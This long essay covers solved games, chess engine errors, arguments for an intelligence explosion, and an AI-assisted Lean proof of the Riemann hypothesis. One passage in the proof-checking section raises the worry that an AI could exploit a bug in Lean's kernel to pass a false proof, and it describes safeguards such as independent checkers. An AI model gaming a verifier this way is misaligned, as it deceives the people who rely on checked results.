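Perfect play is a higher standard than beating everyone. A perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that never loses at checkers, a game with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Computers recorded the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, starting with one piece and working up. Other programs searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached these recorded positions. The project began in 1989 and ended in 2007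 with a proof that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa (2023) showed by a similar computation, in *Othello is Solved*, that Othello is also a draw.

In checkers, the best human player was already close to the limit. Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program Schaeffer's group built, and illness cut short a rematch. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but even a perfect opponent can only draw with someone who makes no losing mistakes, and Tinsley rarely made one.

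Chess leaves more room. Researchers have complete tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In one of these positions White can force mate, but it takes 549 moves against the best defence, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). (That count ignores the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.)

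Grandmasters also miss much shorter wins. Lichess' *Op1* describes new tables covering about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practice. The tables show that White had a win in a drawn 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one move would have saved Black in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match.

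Chess programs make mistakes too. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the neural networks of two leading programs on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, the networks chose a wrong move in 1 to 2 per cent of positions. Searching just 400 positions removed many of these errors, but programs still get some positions wrong after a long search. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced mate after examining 60 million positions, because 92.5 per cent of them followed a different first move. Stockfish found the mate after examining about 500 million.

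The best chess programs still don't play perfectly. Stockfish's developers test new versions in pairs of games, with each side playing the same opening once as White and once as Black. A perfect player would never lose a pair. If the opening is a win for White, it would win as White and at worst lose as Black, and if the opening is a draw, it would lose neither game. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against version 18, but both versions lost some pairs, so both still make mistakes. Nobody knows how much stronger a program could become. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that neither people nor programs have any hope of finding the true value of most chess positions.

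### Arguments that machines can go much further

In his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a phrase that *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes. Living forever and talking to one another would not help machines solve undecidable problems, because one Turing machine can simulate any number of others. But machines could surpass people just by accumulating more knowledge than people can.

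The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, a feedback loop that Good said would result in an "intelligence explosion". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that people still had the advantage in imagination.

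Two of the theorems would limit Good's machine. By Rice's theorem, it would have no general method for checking what its designs do on every input. By Gödel's second theorem, it couldn't prove the consistency of a successor that reasoned from the same axioms, unless its own axioms were inconsistent. It would be stuck if it required such a proof, but it could test its successors instead, as engineers do.

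Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. That will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. A more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be cleverer, but engineers can usually improve a learning method. The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

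A small change in that thesis makes a large difference. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He thinks a ceiling near human level is unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

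Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works if some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and other abilities improve along with it. How many others would improve is an open question.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways to be far ahead of people: speed superintelligence; collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds; and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

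Combinatorial explosion limits how much either greater speed or a larger collective can help. Collectives are also limited by work that can't be shared out. If 5 per cent of a task must be done in sequence, adding helpers can make it at most 20 times faster. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could explore many approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem at once, but each agent still had to work through its own argument in order. Quality is the most promising of the three for hard problems, because a better reasoner might find a method that avoids the search. But for some problems, such as deciding whether statements about addition are true, no method avoids combinatorial explosion in the worst case.

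### Faster computers and better ideas

How much a machine gains from running a thousand times faster depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n:

| Steps needed | Largest problem it can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | About 32 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger |
| 2^n | About 10 units larger |
| 2^(2^n) | Less than one unit larger |

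Chess programs are in the fourth row. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35. A method called alpha-beta search skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, which in the best case reduces the factor to the square root of 35, or about 6. A thousandfold gain in speed then lets the program look only four moves further ahead, two for each side. Modern programs skip much more, so the same gain in speed lets them look further ahead than that.

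Better methods greatly reduced the search needed to solve checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that, even on very optimistic assumptions, a plain search would have to examine 8^47 positions, or about 10^42. Alpha-beta search would have reduced this to about 10^21. By combining the ten-piece table with a search that concentrated on the positions easiest to settle, they needed only about 10^14. Hardware would have to double in speed more than 90 times to give the same improvement over plain search, which would take over 180 years at one doubling every two years.

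Hardware still mattered. The table for eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month in 2001. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson and colleagues (2022) attribute at least half of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, though that power had been growing by 38 to 145 per cent a year.

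Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in Thompson's five fields. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. According to the summary, Thorstad also thinks the evidence suggests the opposite of Bostrom's assumption that systems get easier to improve as they become more powerful.

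This is good evidence that faster hardware alone brings diminishing returns, but whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. In chess ratings, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a rating rises by the same amount every year, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers notes more generally that changing the scale can make the same progress look explosive or slow. We can also learn little from this evidence about a system that finds better methods, which is what Good had in mind.

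### Why a general predictor has to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a different kind of limit, on how simple a very general reasoner can be. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor that learns to predict any sequence a program can generate, but no computer can run it.

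Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some sequence. A program can produce such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and printing the opposite of its prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor.

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence that some program of up to 10,000 bits generates. If the predictor were much shorter than 10,000 bits, the program that contradicts it would also be shorter than 10,000 bits, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. A predictor this general therefore needs roughly 10,000 bits or more. Legg also showed that predictors of about this minimum length exist.

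Proving that a particular predictor is this general runs into incompleteness:

1. Write a program that searches all the proofs in some consistent formal system for one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of up to 10,000 bits. If the program finds such a proof, it prints that predictor.
2. The search program can be short. It has to contain the axioms and the number 10,000, which takes only 14 bits.
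3. If the search succeeded, the short search program would be a complete description of the predictor.
4. But no predictor this general has such a short description, so the system contains no such proof.

Legg estimated that the limit for reasonable formal systems is around 1,000 bits, far smaller than any modern AI system. Engineers can build and test more general predictors beyond that limit, but they can't prove within the formal system how general those predictors are.

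The theorem sets no upper limit on how general a machine can be, but it does restrict Good's intelligence explosion. A program that designs its successor without outside data is itself a description of that successor, so the successor can't be much more general than the program's length allows. This restriction doesn't apply to a machine that learns from the world. People are subject to the same limits as machines, provided that a computer can simulate them.

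Legg's difficult sequences are also unlike those people usually want to predict. One simple but extremely slow predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to calculate. So if predictors have unlimited time, the only sequences that require a complex one are practically impossible to compute.

### Whether machines could think thoughts that people cannot

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. His argument starts with computers: a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Brains can use paper and computers as extra memory, so no machine's hardware allows thoughts that a person's brain could never have. Deutsch also holds that the ability to create explanations doesn't come in degrees. On this view, machines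 could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people could use the same technology to catch up.

A person with enough time and paper could run Stockfish by hand. Stockfish examines more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so a person working through one position a second would need about 16 years to reproduce one second of its search. Even then, the person might not understand why the chosen move was good. Universality guarantees that people can carry out any program step by step, but there is no comparable proof that they can understand every explanation.

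The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but apparently not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered fork. Human minds are also products of biology, so Chomsky expects them to have limits too. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the link between brain and consciousness is beyond human understanding because people can't form the concept that would explain it, a limit he called cognitive closure. Daniel Dennett objected that the rat can't understand the question, while people can state the problem of consciousness. But the halting problem shows that being able to state a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it.

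A human mind running a thousand times faster would get through the 167 years for which the Riemann hypothesis has been open in about two months. If Deutsch is right, such a mind could understand anything a machine could, given enough time, but if McGinn is right, it would be no closer to explaining consciousness after a thousand years than after one. The writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

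A thousandfold gain in memory is harder to judge. People can keep only about four items in mind at once, and some ideas may be out of reach because they require relating hundreds of parts that make no sense separately. If so, more memory would bring those ideas within reach, but more time would not. Language models offer some evidence that size can matter in this way. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the largest version added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the smallest versions, with the same basic design and training text, nearly always failed. A difference in scale produced what looks like a difference in kind, which fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's, though it doesn't show that every gap would close in the same way.

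### Reasoning outside mathematics

A proof assistant can reject a machine's invalid proofs at once, but no program can check a business strategy or an explanation of the First World War as reliably. A machine that generates a thousand such answers still has to choose one, and it may be no better at choosing than at producing them.

Sometimes the available information isn't enough to determine the answer. Suppose someone encrypts an English message by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another, which can be done in about 4 × 10^26 ways. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a message of roughly 30 letters is usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. With only ten letters, many readings fit, and neither a person nor the fastest possible computer can tell from the text alone which one the sender meant.

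In other cases the information exists but takes time to collect. If developing a drug takes four years of research and planning and six years of trials, thinking a thousand times faster would cut the four years to a day and a half, but the trials would still take six years. A better reasoner might save more time by choosing a drug that is less likely to fail.

Much paid work needs several kinds of ability at once. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as that of the professional who did the job. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6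 Astra. Astra fell short of the professionals on most projects even though it had translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean that September.

The abilities that Chalmers hoped would rise together have therefore risen very unevenly, although the rapid improvement suggests that the gap in freelance work may not last. A second freelancer wouldn't score 100 per cent, because some of their work would be worse than the original, so a score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that the agent is 41.3 per cent as good as a person. Professionals have already completed every project in the index, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how far beyond people a machine could go.

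## Proofs that a machine finds and no person understands

A machine can check the first proof of a theorem line by line, even if no person could have found the proof or can follow it. There is no earlier proof to compare it with, whereas evaluators of freelance projects can compare an AI agent's work with a professional's.

### Why a weaker reasoner can check a stronger one

Checking a formal proof takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. It involves no choices about what to try next, so it requires none of the skill that went into finding the proof. Alpöge and Claude worked for six weeks on their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the day after the proof's release, an independently written checker had gone through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on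 and found no errors.

The proof assistant Lean relies on a small core program called the kernel. Other parts of Lean help people and AI systems write proofs, but a bug in those parts shouldn't let a false theorem through, because the kernel still has to accept every step.

A bug in the kernel is more serious. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) wrote that people had found very few dangerous kernel bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had never seen one try this unless somebody asked it to. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit a kernel bug, but bet that the Riemann proof would stand. So far nobody had needed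 to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, although several results without one had already failed.

One safeguard is to use several checkers written by different programmers, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an exported copy of the Riemann proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

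Breitner had just created con-leche, one of the two checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness, when the Riemann proof appeared. Such a proof always depends on some assumption. Proving that the checker never accepts a false theorem also proves that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The proof for con-leche relies on set theory instead, so trusting the checker requires trusting set theory.

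### Interactive proofs

A checker can do even more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time and a supply of random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker. If the claim is false, the prover will almost certainly fail, whatever answers it gives.

For example, the prover might claim that a formula is true on a certain number of rows of its truth table. Suppose it claims that "A or B" is true on all four rows, when it is true on only three.

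1. The checker turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A or B" becomes a + b − ab, which equals 1 on the three true rows and 0 on the other.
2. The checker asks for an expression in a alone that gives the number of true rows for each value of a. The right answer is a + 1, because there is one true row when a is 0 and there are two when a is 1.
3. The values for 0 and 1 have to add up to the claimed total. Since a + 1 gives 1 + 2 = 3, the prover has to send something else, such as 2a + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
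4. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and substitutes it for a. The prover's expression gives 21. But a + b − ab becomes 10 − 9b, which is 10 when b is 0 and 1 when b is 1, a total of 11. The checker rejects the claim.

The checker would have missed the false claim only if it had picked 0, the only number that makes a + 1 and 2a + 1 equal. With more variables, the checker can't work out the total in step 4, so it asks the prover for another expression and repeats the process, removing one variable each time. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal for at most d numbers, so the checker will almost certainly catch a false claim if it picks from a large enough range.

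A formula with 400 variables has a truth table that would exceed Lloyd's limit, but the checker would need only 400 rounds of questions, using numbers of about 120 digits, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The prover would still have to find the answer, and the method doesn't make that any easier.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to show that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE. One such problem is deciding who can force a win at Othello on an n × n board. A perfect Othello program could therefore convince a much weaker one that White wins from some position, without teaching it anything about how to play.

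The checker can't convince others by showing them the conversation, because anyone who knew the random numbers in advance could have made up answers to support a false claim. A formal proof avoids this problem because anyone can recheck it.

### Checking the statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's two-line version in Lean omits "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean still accepts the code as a meaningful statement. This mistake does little harm because it makes the statement unprovable, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove could go unnoticed because the proof would still be valid.

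Some statements depend on long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

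The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write a formal statement of it. Loeffler and Stoll had published one in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof.

### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

Alpöge released 175,187 files of code without comments, according to Maier. The code had 17 million lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib, which Hales (2026) puts at 2.5 million in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. No paper came with it. Alpöge said that a written version by Claude had passed 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. The first theorem in that version began with the observation that a number other than one half must be more or less than one half. Three days later, he called the page count a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human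 Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's bet that most of the work was unnecessary.

Alpöge was soon proved right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. They also released a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter edition in a five-hour run. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people 20 work-years. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof has to be, though Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, had cited the original's 250,000 pages as a sign that the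 result was "hardly elegant".

Even a much shorter proof can be hard to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes. It reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses but fully proves none of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves a key estimate unproved. By then mathematicians could explain how the hypothesis follows from certain estimates, but they still depended on the Lean code to prove those estimates.

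Maier wrote in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People did have a partial explanation, because Alpöge had described the main idea, which was to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without understanding the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a formal proof gives certainty, but argue that a real solution must also be intelligible. On this view, OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes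 question in September without clearly solving the problem.

De Toffoli and Duede apply the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They add that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each reader can check the proof on their own.

Mathematicians often take one another's word that a proof is correct, as they did for two decades with the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Riemann proof, and several people have done so independently. They have to trust the software, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. A readable proof can also be wrong, as readers of Masullo's draft found within hours.

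Other results follow from the theorem alone, which is another reason not to call it empty. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that relied on no other unproved assumption became theorems as soon as the hypothesis was proved, whether or not anyone understood why it was true. It also follows that Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Koellner's example of a doubtful system, is consistent.

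But Aaronson points out that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which puts the zeros within 3/8 of Riemann's line. He thought this weaker version had most of the same consequences for number theory. If so, much of the full proof's value lies in its ideas, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that people can't use those ideas until somebody explains them.

Aaronson made a similar point about OpenAI's October papers. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. He said this was a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people were happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI too. People can learn from machine proofs. Alpöge, for example, had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a simpler form of Stepanov's method, which the Riemann proof extends. But Aaronson thinks explaining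 the Riemann proof will probably take years.

Tao calls this process digestion, and he ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. McBurnett quotes Tao's 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao also wants AI to help with this. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, October 2026) proposes a project meant to enhance human understanding of mathematics "rather than substitute for it".

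Sanderson (2026) explains in *If math is more than proof* why this would require a change in incentives. Mathematicians have treated new proofs as a sign of understanding, but a proof is no longer a reliable sign if machines can produce ones that nobody understands. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They showed that every map in a certain standard form contains at least one arrangement of countries from a list of more than a thousand. They then used a computer to show that no arrangement on the list could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours. The computation took over 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

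In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read it through and see that it was right. Nobody could do that with the proof of the four-color theorem, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on the experiment of running a computer program. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted it had changed what they meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need a proof to be surveyable to check it, but that surveyability isn't what makes it a proof.

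Later work supported Teller's view that the theorem was true. In 1997, Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a version of it in Coq. Kempe's earlier proof had been wrong even though it was surveyable.

History gives less reason to expect that understanding will follow. For decades after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by computer in 1976, nobody found a proof that a person could check by hand. The Riemann proof may be easier to understand, because it draws on existing theory and doesn't depend on a huge number of separate cases. But Alpöge did not understand its whole strategy from the start, whereas Appel and Haken understood theirs.

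### Whether an unread proof is better reasoning

If exceeding human reasoning means solving a problem that no person has solved, a correct proof is enough, even if no one has read it. The Riemann hypothesis is an imperfect example because Marcus is right that Alpöge's expert guidance was essential. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so the model deserves more credit for the ones that were new and correct.

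A machine's proof that no person has read is weak evidence that the machine is right more often than people. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes without that check, and one success is not enough to estimate its average accuracy.

Whether the machine was faster than people depends on the task. It took six weeks to solve a problem that people had failed to solve since 1859, but by early December nobody had finished an explanation that mathematicians could follow.

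The strictest meaning requires a machine to match people on every problem that any of them can solve, which no single proof could establish. If explaining a proof is part of reasoning, Claude's 60,000-page draft also fell well short of what a good mathematician would write, though the rewrite five days after the release suggests that Claude could do better.

Some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to read in a lifetime. A machine could still find and check a proof of such a theorem, but no person or machine could write a proof that someone could finish reading.
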